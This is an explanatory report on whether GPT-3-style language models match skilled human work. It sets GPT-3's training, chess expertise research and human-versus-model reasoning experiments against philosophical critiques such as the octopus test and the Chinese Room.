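# Do GPT-3-style language models show insight comparable to skilled human work?

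## GPT-3 and the argument about skilled work

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 and opened to outside developers that June. A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to do this. But users soon had it producing poems, press releases and working computer code, and an argument began over what these results showed. Some held that composers, lawyers drafting briefs and doctors making diagnoses do much the same thing, recognising patterns learned from earlier cases and improvising on them. Others replied that a program that predicts text imitates the products of understanding without understanding anything itself. A third group doubts that the argument can be settled until both sides say what they would count as intelligence.

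### How the model turns text into probabilities

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3's design. GPT-3 handles text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words and average about 0.7 of a word each. It is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, ten times as many as any earlier densely connected model. The network turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes the lists through 96 layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention revises each token's list based on the tokens before it, giving more weight to those that training has made relevant. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,400 words, and any earlier text has no effect on the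 prediction.

Training compares these probabilities with real text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and the training loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these token probabilities.

loss = − Σ log p(token k | tokens 1 to k − 1)

A small example with invented numbers shows what this amounts to. A case note reads "Fever, stiff neck, cannot bear bright light; the likeliest diagnosis is", and the model has to predict the next word. (Suppose that each candidate is a single token.)

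| Next word | Model's probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| meningitis | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| influenza | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| migraine | 0.05 | 3.00 |

All other tokens share the remaining 0.10. If the note continues with "meningitis", the loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51 in natural logarithms. If it continues with "migraine", the loss is nearly six times as large. The training procedure then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes this process as giving a positive reward to the word that actually came next and zero reward to every other word, so that the wrong words lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

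A model that puts too much probability on its best guess has a higher average loss. Suppose that of a hundred notes with this beginning, sixty continue with meningitis, twenty-five with influenza, five with migraine and ten with something else. The probabilities in the table then give an average loss of about 1.03, counting "something else" as one outcome. A model that put 0.90 on meningitis, 0.05 on influenza, 0.01 on migraine and 0.04 on the rest would average 1.36, although its first choice is the same. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states the general result that the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true distribution of the text, though no real model can be expected to reach that optimum.

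Two features of GPT-3's training matter when comparing the model with a doctor. First, the model is trained to predict the word a note's writer used, even if the writer was wrong about the patient. Second, the loss weights every token equally, so failing to predict "the" can add as much to the loss as failing to predict "meningitis". Brown and colleagues list this equal weighting among the limits of their method.

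Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on five collections of text. The largest came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by keeping mainly pages that resembled better-edited sources. They added a second collection of web pages, two of books, and the English Wikipedia. Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of the training mix, the other web pages 22, the two book collections 8 each and Wikipedia 3. Training ran over 300 billion tokens, roughly 210 billion words. It covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. None of the five collections is specific to law, medicine or music, so anything GPT-3 learned about those subjects came from general collections. Brown and colleagues concede that this is far more text than a person meets in a lifetime.

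### Samples, prompts and later systems

A trained model outputs only probabilities. To produce text, a second procedure picks a token, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again. For a set of poems in the manner of Wallace Stevens, Brown and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. This method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, then draws at random from those tokens. Applied to the case note, it would keep the three words in the table and write "meningitis" two times in three, "influenza" a little more than one time in four, and "migraine" about one time in eighteen. The same prompt can therefore produce different diagnoses on different runs, so a single striking output is weak evidence of what a model usually does. Brown and colleagues used methods that did not involve chance for other tasks. They compared the probabilities of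 the offered answers for multiple-choice questions, and for short free answers they used a search that tracks several promising continuations at once.

The main claim of the 2020 paper was that a large language model can pick up a task from its prompt. Earlier practice was to take a trained model and train it further on thousands of examples of one task. Brown and colleagues instead gave the model a prompt containing an instruction, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and then a new case to complete. A prompt might hold twenty case notes, each with its diagnosis, and end on a twenty-first without one. In this method, called in-context learning, the model's parameters don't change, and the examples affect its output only as part of the text it is completing. Few-shot prompts contain several examples, one-shot prompts contain one, and zero-shot prompts contain none. Brown and colleagues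 built such a large model partly to test a guess that this ability would grow with size.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes a model as developing "a broad set of skills and pattern recognition abilities" in training, then using them to adapt to a task or recognise it. The paper leaves open which of the two happens. The possibilities range from recognising a task already practised in training, perhaps in another format, to learning a skill from scratch. The paper suggests that translation is probably near the first end of this range and the use of made-up words near the second. It fairly adds that it is also unclear what people learn from scratch.

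They also expected text prediction alone to run into limits, and suggested learning objectives from people, reinforcement learning, and adding images as likely remedies. Later systems have used all three. Post-training follows text prediction and uses human ratings or rewards for correct answers. Murati (2022), in *Language & Coding Creativity*, describes an early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in which human trainers reinforced the outputs they wanted and discouraged others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the usual method adapts a language model into a reward model, which scores outputs. Such training can penalise a bad answer directly, which the text-prediction loss never does. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier, prompting alone could produce such steps. *Dive into Deep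 Learning* (2021), a textbook, reports that the words "Let's think step by step" were enough to get large models to write them with decent accuracy. Many current systems can also use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The success of a system with such training or tools shows only in part what text prediction achieves, since rewards for correct answers or a looked-up source may account for much of it. In this report, "GPT-3-style model" therefore means a large network trained mainly to predict the next token of human text, and includes later descendants only where stated.

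### Insight, abstraction and improvisation

The word "insight" has two senses, and people arguing about GPT-3 can easily switch between them without noticing. In ordinary use, insight is grasping something important that is not obvious, as when a lawyer notices that a long dispute over a lease depends on the date of one letter. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for solving a problem by seeing it in a new way, often suddenly and after being stuck. They consider its core to be restructuring, a change in how the solver represents the problem. For example, a doctor might spend a week looking for one disease that explains every symptom, then restructure the problem by realizing that the patient has two.

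Insight in the ordinary sense is largely a quality of results, so a reader can look for it in the text, but psychologists use the word for a process. A correct answer from a model doesn't show that the model was ever stuck or that any representation changed, just as a student's correct answer may come from insight, routine or having seen the question on an old exam.

Pattern recognition is responding to a new case through its likeness to earlier ones. The likeness can be at any level of generality, so the term covers both a clerk who matches a form by its letterhead and a judge who sees that a dispute about software raises the same question as an old one about a borrowed horse. Only the judge needs abstraction, which is a representation of what different cases share that also fits a case with new surface features. An infant with meningitis may show none of the signs in the note above. A doctor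 who has learned only what the textbook case looks like will miss it, but one who understands what the disease does may recognize it.

Improvisation is producing a fitting continuation in real time by recombining learned material under constraints. This describes GPT-3's sampling almost literally, because the model adds one token at a time and cannot take back a token it has sampled. It fits a jazz soloist better than a composer, who can revise. The word can also be a criticism. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a July 2020 symposium by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, Shannon Vallor used "instantaneous improvisation" to describe what she thought was wrong with the model's essays.

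### The argument in four premises

The argument that GPT-3 does what skilled people do has no standard version, and people who accept one part of it often reject another. The full argument has four premises.

1. Skilled work such as composing, drafting a brief or diagnosing consists largely in recognising learned patterns and improvising on them.
2. GPT-3-style models do the same formal kind of thing.
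3. They do it to a comparable standard.
4. Whatever does that kind of thing to that standard meets a reasonable criterion of intelligence.

If all four premises hold, GPT-3-style models meet a reasonable criterion of intelligence, but it doesn't follow that they have insight. Because the first premise includes the word "largely", someone could accept all four and still hold that insight belongs to the part of skilled work that premise leaves out. To get from intelligence to insight, a defender has to add that the insight we admire in a composer or a doctor is itself recognition and improvisation done well. This is easier to defend for the ordinary sense of "insight" than for the psychologists' sense.

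Premise 1 is a claim about people, so no result from a language model can establish it. It needs evidence that experts perform well mainly because they remember many cases and patterns, and less because they reason from principles or search deliberately. It also needs a limit on what counts as a pattern. If any similarity counts, however general, then even a proof from first principles is pattern recognition, because the mathematician recognises that a rule applies, and the premise becomes trivially true. A useful version would name something skilled people do that is neither recognition nor improvisation, and show that it makes up the smaller share of their work.

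Whether the doctor and the model do "the same formal kind of thing", as premise 2 claims, depends on the level of description. A description that mentions only taking in symptoms and giving a diagnosis also fits a printed chart, while one that requires the same machinery rules out the comparison, since a brain does not run on matrix multiplication. A defender needs a description between the two, in which both the doctor and the model hold a representation of many past cases, use it to rank continuations of the present one, and produce an answer piece by piece. Murati, then an executive at OpenAI, took a similar position about ordinary talk. She wrote that a person who walks into a room and says "I need a" has a short list of words that would make sense next, and that the list shrinks further if the room is a kitchen and the speaker is covered in mud. "Human speech works this same way", she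 wrote. Premise 2 extends this idea from filling a gap in a sentence to drafting a brief, for which the models would need abstractions that carry over to new cases as well as a large memory for phrases. The doctor's answer is also about a patient, while the model's training target is a note, and a defender has to explain why this makes no difference to the form of the activity.

The third premise is the one that tests can decide, but the testers must first choose whether to compare the model with a newly qualified doctor, a specialist, or a member of the public with a search engine. Murati claimed only that GPT-3 came close to human comprehension on complex reading tests. A fair trial would normally be a blind comparison, in which judges rate the work without knowing whether a person or a machine made it. The experimenters should not pick out the machine's best attempts unless they do the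 same for the people. They also have to deal with contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. A model that has already seen the test may still be very good, but its score no longer shows how good it is. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug in their filter left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect afterwards.

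Whether premise 4 is true depends mostly on how we define "intelligence". In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's, and by a criterion of that kind the premise is close to true by definition. Other criteria require goals, contact with the world through perception and action, or the ability to go on learning, and equal performance at a desk job would not satisfy them. Anyone defending the premise needs a reason to prefer a criterion like Turing's. The criterion should also exclude a pocket calculator, even though it outdoes any accountant at sums, and include a solicitor who is competent but unimaginative.

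## The case that skilled work is learned pattern recognition

Some of the best evidence for premise 1, the claim about how skilled people work, comes from chess, where ratings measure skill closely and experimenters can score a player's memory of a position piece by piece. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they searched, but the masters considered better moves. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to find out what the masters were seeing.

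### What a chess master sees

Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. They took positions from published games between strong players, and made others by putting the pieces on random squares. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On middle-game positions, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore depended on the pieces being arranged as they are in real games, rather than on a better memory in general.

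Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only a few items in mind at once, but a master's items are larger. A castled king behind its pawns is several pieces to a beginner and one familiar group, or chunk, to a master. They used the pauses between placements to tell where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand side by side or match in colour, while pieces separated by a longer pause had such links about as often as chance would produce. Sixty of the master's 77 chunks belonged to three familiar types.

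In a follow-up with nine further positions, the master rebuilt the four he already knew with 83 per cent accuracy and the other five with 79 per cent. This matters for the comparison with language models because his skill lay in recognising small configurations that recur across many games, rather than in recalling whole games, so it also worked on positions he had never seen.

Other results fit this account less well. Chase and Simon expected the master to recall larger chunks than the other two players but the same number of them. He also recalled more chunks, averaging 7.7 in the middle games against the others' 5.7 and 5.3. They suggested that he might organise his chunks into larger structures, or that he was filling in parts of the position from general knowledge of how such games go. Filling in goes beyond recognition, since the player has to work out where a piece ought to stand.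 The finding on random boards also needs some correction, because Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that experts have superior memory even for random material from their own field. Chase and Simon tested only three players, but they reproduced de Groot's result, and a textbook chart, Macmillan's *Chess memory*, averages 13 experiments of this kind.

Chase and Simon connected remembering positions with finding good moves by proposing that years of practice turn slow, conscious deduction into fast perception, so that a master who says he "sees" the right move is speaking accurately. Rapid chess offers a rough check on this. According to Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, a grandmaster who has time only to react to the first cues on the board may fall below grandmaster level but will almost always play at master level. If that is right,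 recognition accounts for most of a grandmaster's strength and time to think accounts for the rest. The same passage explains expert intuition in general, including a manager's, as knowledge plus the ability to recognise when it applies.

Herbert Simon (1992) made a slightly weaker claim in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, writing that people solve problems by "selective heuristic search and recognition of familiar cues". Heuristic search means using rules of thumb to guide which possibilities to try, so his account includes working things out as well as recognizing patterns. The evidence from chess leaves open how much other kinds of work depend on search.

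### Composing, judging and diagnosing

One amateur's account of composing music fits the view closely, even though a composer has to make something new. In *How far away is this from being implementable?*, oceaninthemiddleofanisland, an online commenter on GPT-3, describes listening to the piece so far, "hearing" a possible continuation of a few bars, and rushing to write it down before it fades. The music comes without deliberate thought, contains many recognisable patterns, and shows the influence of whatever the commenter has been listening to, such as jazz from the 1930s and 40s. The commenter gave up piano lessons at the first grade and avoided formal instruction, but has whistled almost constantly since the age of eight or nine. The commenter guesses that one unconscious process predicts the next note and another judges whether the result sounds good.

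This is one person's introspection, and Chase and Simon thought that a chess player's perception was probably too fast for introspection. The commenter may also be atypical, since friends who had taken up composing said they found melodies hard to come by. The account also includes more than continuation. To add harmony, the commenter records a whistled tune of ten or twelve seconds, whistles a lower line over the playback, and repeats this until the chords are right, which involves comparing the result with a standard.

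Other trades fit the view to different degrees. Jazz soloists and singers of oral epic rely on stock phrases that suit the harmony or the metre, which lets them perform without pausing. Simon listed two early computer programs, INTERNIST and MYCIN, among the working models of how medical experts diagnose. A common-law judge openly reasons from likeness by asking which earlier decisions a new dispute resembles. Unlike a chess master, though, the judge must also explain why the resemblance matters, and the losing side can challenge that explanation on appeal.

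### Planning, checking and answering for the work

One objection is that much of what experts do seems to come after recognition. A lawyer plans a brief before writing it, looks up each case it cites, cuts arguments that no longer seem good, and signs the result. On this view, recognition supplies a first draft, and the skill lies mostly in what the expert does with it.

A defender can reply that planning and checking are largely learned responses too. An experienced lawyer checks a particular citation because similar ones have caused trouble before. Revision may also be recognition, applied to one's own draft. The commenter who hears music in advance pointed out that GPT-3 had to produce in one pass what human poets reach through several drafts. The commenter found that asking it for a rough translation of a Chinese poem and then for a second draft worked well. This is an anecdote, but it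 suggests that some of GPT-3's weaknesses came from having no chance to revise.

Recognition can also go wrong, and experts need some way of knowing when. Daniel Kahneman had studied the biases of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein belonged to a school that studied skilled decisions in real settings. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that professional intuition is sometimes marvellous and sometimes flawed, and that its likely quality depends on whether the environment is predictable enough to learn and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares for clients may fail the first, even for someone with decades of experience.

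Experts are overconfident in some of their flawed impressions, so an expert has to judge whether her confidence is reliable in the kind of case she is facing. A defender of the pattern-recognition view can reply that this judgment is also a learned pattern. That is a fair reply for a doctor who finds out which patients she misdiagnosed, but it fails for one who never finds out, because further experience gives her nothing to learn from.

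The same conditions suggest a difficulty for GPT-3, because its training corrected its predictions against what people wrote, not against what happened to patients. By Kahneman and Klein's test, its predictions about how people write about illness deserve more trust than its judgements about who is ill, except where good medical writing has made the two agree. Medical writing often does, because it records what doctors learned from outcomes, but GPT-3 depends on those doctors for that knowledge.

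Skilled workers also answer for their work. A lawyer bears the consequences if a brief is wrong, and bearing them is not a matter of recognizing patterns. A defender can accept this and keep the premise, which is only that people do skilled work "largely" by pattern recognition. But clients pay a lawyer partly to have someone to hold responsible, so a program that drafted equally well would still match only the drafting.

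### Everyday reasoning in people and models

All of this evidence concerns people. Premise 2 is that language models do the same formal kind of thing, so testing it requires a direct comparison. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models very short stories, each with a blank and two ways to fill it. The 433 problems covered matters such as whether an object moves when someone pushes it. Some required choosing the outcome of an event and others its likely cause.

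The researchers wanted to know whether irrelevant details change the answer. In one story, Chicago is north of a man called Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of him. Another story replaces Chicago with a painting. Someone who reasons from an abstract model of space should find the two equally easy, since turning around changes neither answer. A pattern matcher responds to the whole scene, and a city is associated with compass directions in a way that a painting on a wall is not.

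People answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the details of a question affected their answers. On compass questions, they scored 64 per cent with distant landmarks and 58 per cent with nearby objects. Other differences were far larger. When told that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people said the coffee would get colder. When the story mentioned stew instead, fewer than 1 per cent said it would.

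Carelessness does not explain these answers. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a further 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time raised the likelihood of a wrong answer the second time by a factor of about 3.8, and people wrote justifications for their mistakes. The answer about the stew may not be a mistake, though. A reader who sees stew and a stove in the same short story may reasonably assume that Ali is cooking, and when almost everyone gives the same answer, it looks more like a shared reading than a failure of reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. Either way, the content of the story determined the answer, which is what they set out to test.

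The models tended to make mistakes in the same places as people. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, matched people most closely. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question type, its results correlated with theirs at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averages like these may show only that the same topics are hard for people and models, so agreement on single stories is better evidence. That agreement was weaker, with a correlation of 0.40 for stories that differed only in the object named. But the similarity remained after the researchers accounted for how common the words were and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

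The best-performing models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent because they avoided errors that people often make. Gemma 4 12B scored only 61 per cent. This makes it hard to hold premises 2 and 3 together, since the evidence that models work as people do comes mainly from models that do the task worse than people. People also need no training to do the task, so the results show how they reason about stoves and paintings, but not how a cardiologist reasons about a heart.

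### Inside the models

Studdiford and Lupyan then asked which parts of a model made its answers resemble people's. They examined attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. For each story, they wrote three versions that changed an irrelevant detail, such as "painting" to "mountain", and three that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as "north" to "south". They ran the model on the original story but replaced one head's output with that head's output for an altered version, then measured how far the model's preference for the right answer moved. They called heads content-sensitive if they responded mainly to changes of detail, and abstraction-sensitive if they responded mainly to changes of relation.

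Studdiford and Lupyan next switched heads off by setting their output to zero. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads made Gemma 4 12B's answers much less like people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the similarity less than removing heads at random. The result held on average across 15 models. They conclude that models answer as people do because they match patterns.

The experiment is good evidence that content-sensitive heads matter, but the comparison with random heads may exaggerate how much. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects every later layer, and the researchers drew the random heads from the whole network without matching them by layer. Removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more, so the loss of likeness may have occurred partly because the model was starting to break down. The researchers also found heads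 that carry abstractions, so the results don't show that models lack them. They add that people can reconsider a wrong answer and see the error.

### How general a pattern can be

A pattern can be much more general than a particular image, such as stew on a stove. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most content words in a text, such as nouns and verbs, with invented ones. They kept the word order, small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed", then asked a model to turn the result back into English. Given an altered passage about American law, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the point that federal law overrides conflicting state law, but it replaced the original example, hearing-aid labels, with cigarette warnings.

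The passage came from a published paper and may have been in the model's training data, so the researchers tried texts too new for that. Gemini correctly identified a sports story from the same day as being about American football, partly by interpreting the numbers 88 and 884 as catches and yards. But it described steady growth where the writer had complained of seven years of "relative mediocrity". OpenAI's o3 turned a shopper's question about Dutch bacon into one about the seasoning MSG. When the researchers restored the single word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef. These are selected examples, with fuller results to follow. They suggest that sentence structure carries far more of the meaning than one would expect, but the football story shows that a model can identify the subject and still reverse the writer's judgement.

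Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe language as a set of patterns, ranging from fixed idioms to abstract sentence frames such as "somebody gives somebody something." Each pattern narrows what the others can mean, much as the surrounding words help a reader make out a blurred one. They argue that thought in general also relies on patterns. Adults who can define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one. People manage rigorous reasoning with the help of notation, diagrams and language itself, which let a pattern-matching mind handle larger and more abstract patterns.

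Premise 1 has content wherever it predicts failure, though allowing patterns to be this general again risks making it trivially true. If a chess master's memory depends on familiar configurations, scattering the pieces should destroy most of his advantage, and it did. If everyday reasoning depends on the whole scene, swapping coffee for stew should change the answer even though the rule stays the same, and it did. A master with good general memory would have kept his advantage, and people applying an abstract rule would have given the same answer.

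I find the same reply less convincing for the strongest models and for formal reasoning. By this test, a mathematician whose proof holds whatever its symbols stand for is not matching patterns in the sense that makes the claim interesting, whether or not the proof uses notation. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 also passed many of the problems on which irrelevant details misled people. Studdiford and Lupyan think that such models still match patterns but have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task. This is a guess, because they could not inspect those models. Separate tests address whether models' abstractions carry over to new problems.

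### Three meanings of "the same formal kind"

Premise 2 can mean three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. Two systems have the same input-output behaviour if they give the same answers to the same questions, mistakes included. They follow the same procedure if they reach those answers by the same steps. They share a mechanism if the parts that carry out the steps work in the same way. For example, to multiply 12 by 7, one child might add 12 seven times and another might do long multiplication. Both get 84, but they follow different procedures. A computer program that does long multiplication follows the same procedure as the second child but uses a different mechanism.

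| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Chess recall (Chase and Simon) | A procedure in people: recognise a familiar group, then act on it. No model took part. |
| The amateur composer (oceaninthemiddleofanisland) | A procedure in one person, by introspection |
| Answers to everyday problems (Studdiford and Lupyan) | Similar input-output behaviour, closest in models of middling accuracy |
| Switching off attention heads (Studdiford and Lupyan) | A mechanism in models. The matching mechanism in people is an inference from similar answers. |
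| Nonsense texts (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas) | A similar procedure, by analogy with reading blurred words. The behaviour differs, since people seem to do worse. |

Procedure is the meaning that best suits the argument, because it is the middle level of description that premise 2 needs. Simon held that psychologists can explain thinking at the level of its steps without waiting for an account of neurons, just as Mendel worked out the rules of heredity without knowing about DNA. If Simon was right, the difference between a brain and a set of matrix multiplications does not by itself refute premise 2.

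But Simon also set a demanding standard for claims about procedure. He wanted a computer model that does the same task as a person and predicts the person's behaviour step by step. Studdiford and Lupyan's closest result is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the problems that people more often got wrong. This shows that the same problems were hard for both, but it shows little about the steps either took. The essay *Against LLM Reductionism* points out that knowing a model learned by predicting the next token does not tell us how it now works. So critics cannot infer from this training that the model must be doing something shallow, nor can defenders infer from the human text it learned from that it must be doing what the writers did. A better test would follow a doctor and a model through the same case, revealing the findings one at a time, and compare which diagnoses each considered,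 in what order, and what led each to revise them.

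## The case that predicting text falls short of understanding

If GPT-3's training doesn't reveal how it works, critics need another reason to deny that it understands what it writes. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several, each based on something a text predictor lacks, such as a history of its own or contact with the things words stand for. Some of them also expected this lack to cause mistakes, so later systems can prove them wrong by avoiding those mistakes. That test doesn't apply to critics who allow that a machine could write perfectly and still understand nothing.

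### Understanding as a lifelong labour

In *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, Vallor expands an argument she first made in the 2020 symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues.

1. Understanding is a labour that people carry on together all their lives, as they build and repair the connections of sense that tie them to other people, things, times and places.
2. Only something with a history can take part in this labour, because each new connection has to hold against earlier ones and against other people's questions.
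3. GPT-3 has no such history and starts afresh with every prompt.
4. So GPT-3 does not understand, however clever any single piece of its writing may be.

Vallor's main example is an essay that the philosopher Raphaël Millière got from GPT-3 on whether AI can be conscious. The essay changed sides every few sentences. Vallor thinks someone struggling to work out a position would have noticed this, but GPT-3 was only producing a variation on the millions of human essays in its training data. She compares a songbird that mimics a lullaby with a new father who sings, perhaps out of tune, his own version of the one his mother sang to him. The father's version belongs to a shared history that gives lullabies their point. She says GPT-3's improvisation has no anchor in a world, meaning that it lacks this kind of history.

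The third premise is true of GPT-3, since prompts don't change its parameters. The second is harder to accept. A man who can no longer form lasting memories still understands the sentence he has just heard. Vallor could answer that he relies on understanding he built up before his illness, but GPT-3 also relies on earlier labour, that of the people who wrote its training text. She grants that GPT-3 tracks real features of the way people express thought. The dispute is then over whether other people's labour can count towards understanding. A law student also gets most of what she knows from others, but she goes on to test it in argument with other people, and GPT-3 could not carry the results of one argument into the next.

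Vallor doesn't think people always understand what they say. She finds the same rote repetition and incoherence in extremist groups online. She also takes seriously the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances by extending what we can do without thinking. She could therefore accept that much skilled work is learned pattern recognition and still hold that composers and lawyers sometimes do something else.

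### Form without meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that language models fall short of understanding because their training data contains only form, which is whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page. The paper discusses GPT-3's predecessors, but its argument covers any system trained only to predict text. It defines meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker uses the expression to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent, and intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open.

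1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text receives the expressions alone.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to learn the relation.
4. So such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, which only needs to be coherent. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut"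 refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus has a harder task than GPT-3, because it has overheard only two people's messages. GPT-3's training text includes much about bears and ropes, and someone who has read widely about bears can give useful advice without having seen one. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text makes no difference, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a system that lacks understanding could apply general patterns instead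 of memorising. In Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's experiments, models applied such patterns to turn nonsense texts they could not have memorised back into English.

Bender and Koller's second example makes the third premise easier to examine. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but is never shown a program running. They say the model must fail if asked to execute a program, because its training included nothing about what programs do. Colleagues objected that shared code contains unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

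The text-prediction loss may make that equipment unnecessary. Suppose a file defines a function that doubles a number, and a later test states that doubling 21 should give 42. A model lowers its loss by predicting "42" there, and the most general way to get such predictions right is to work out what the function does. The same applies to medical notes that list a patient's symptoms and then the result of a lumbar puncture. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that text carries no information about anything outside it. That information is still plausibly patchy, especially about things writers rarely spell out because readers know them from having bodies.

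In a comment on the 2020 symposium, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that critics had paid too little attention to what good prediction requires. GPT-3's final layer predicts the next word, but its earlier layers build dozens of intermediate representations of every word in the input and of how those words relate across the whole text. Buckner thought GPT-3 could not write as it did without them. He drew a parallel with image-recognition networks, which people had also dismissed as mere statistics until neuroscientists compared their intermediate layers with recordings from the primate visual system and found similar features at similar depths. He said nobody yet knew whether language models resemble the brain in this way.

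Bender and Koller anticipated claims of this kind. They say that a network's representations capture similarity of meaning, which is a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning itself. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Buckner did not claim that the representations amount to human understanding, and Bender and Koller do not deny that they exist. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a long Twitter discussion in 2018 and notes that it has also caused confusion. Bender's later and better-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", adds a criticism about copying, which is a separate issue.

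### Shared attention and needs of one's own

Children do not seem to learn language from text or sound alone. Bender and Koller cite research in which English-learning infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a person speaking it, but not from Mandarin television. In another study, toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, and failed to learn it from a voice behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which might reach a similar result from vastly more text.

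Carlos Montemayor, another contributor to the symposium, argues that communication requires two parties to attend to something together and form expectations of each other. He adds that language serves needs that depend on the environment, and that only an agent living in an environment has such needs and cares whether it meets them. Because GPT-3 has neither shared attention nor such needs, Montemayor concludes that its output looks like language but falls short of genuine communication.

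Buckner replied to Montemayor's point about attention. Suppose someone tells GPT-3 that Bob has died, that they talked every day and that they used to play Frisbee in the park. GPT-3 answers that Bob was a great man, and the person writes back that Bob was a dog. Buckner expected the correction to shift the network's attention weights away from "talked" and towards "Frisbee", and its later sentences to be about a dog, though he had no access to GPT-3 to check. He thought this at least resembled redirecting a human listener. Even if he was right, the example shows only a program adjusting to a correction, while shared attention also requires each party to be aware of what the other is attending to. The example also doesn't address Montemayor's point about needs.

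Communication may matter less to the question of insight, though, than Montemayor supposes. A reader can find an insight in a medical paper even if its author is dead and the two can't share attention, as long as the paper is right about the disease.

### The Chinese Room

In the symposium, the MIT philosopher Justin Khoo wanted governments to regulate political bots. He argued that free speech does not protect their output because they "speak" only as parrots do, without intending to communicate anything or knowing what thoughts their words express. For the last point, he linked to a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980.

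Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a library of Chinese books and a set of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes back answers so good that the people outside assume the person inside speaks Chinese.

1. A computer program works only by handling symbols according to their form.
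2. The person in the room does the same, and understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding, even if its answers are perfect.

The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system. Perhaps the whole room, with its books and rules, understands Chinese, much as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the rules, leave the room, and still understand no Chinese. His opponents think that such a person would be running a second system in his head that does understand it. Neither side can appeal to an experiment, since they agree about how the room behaves.

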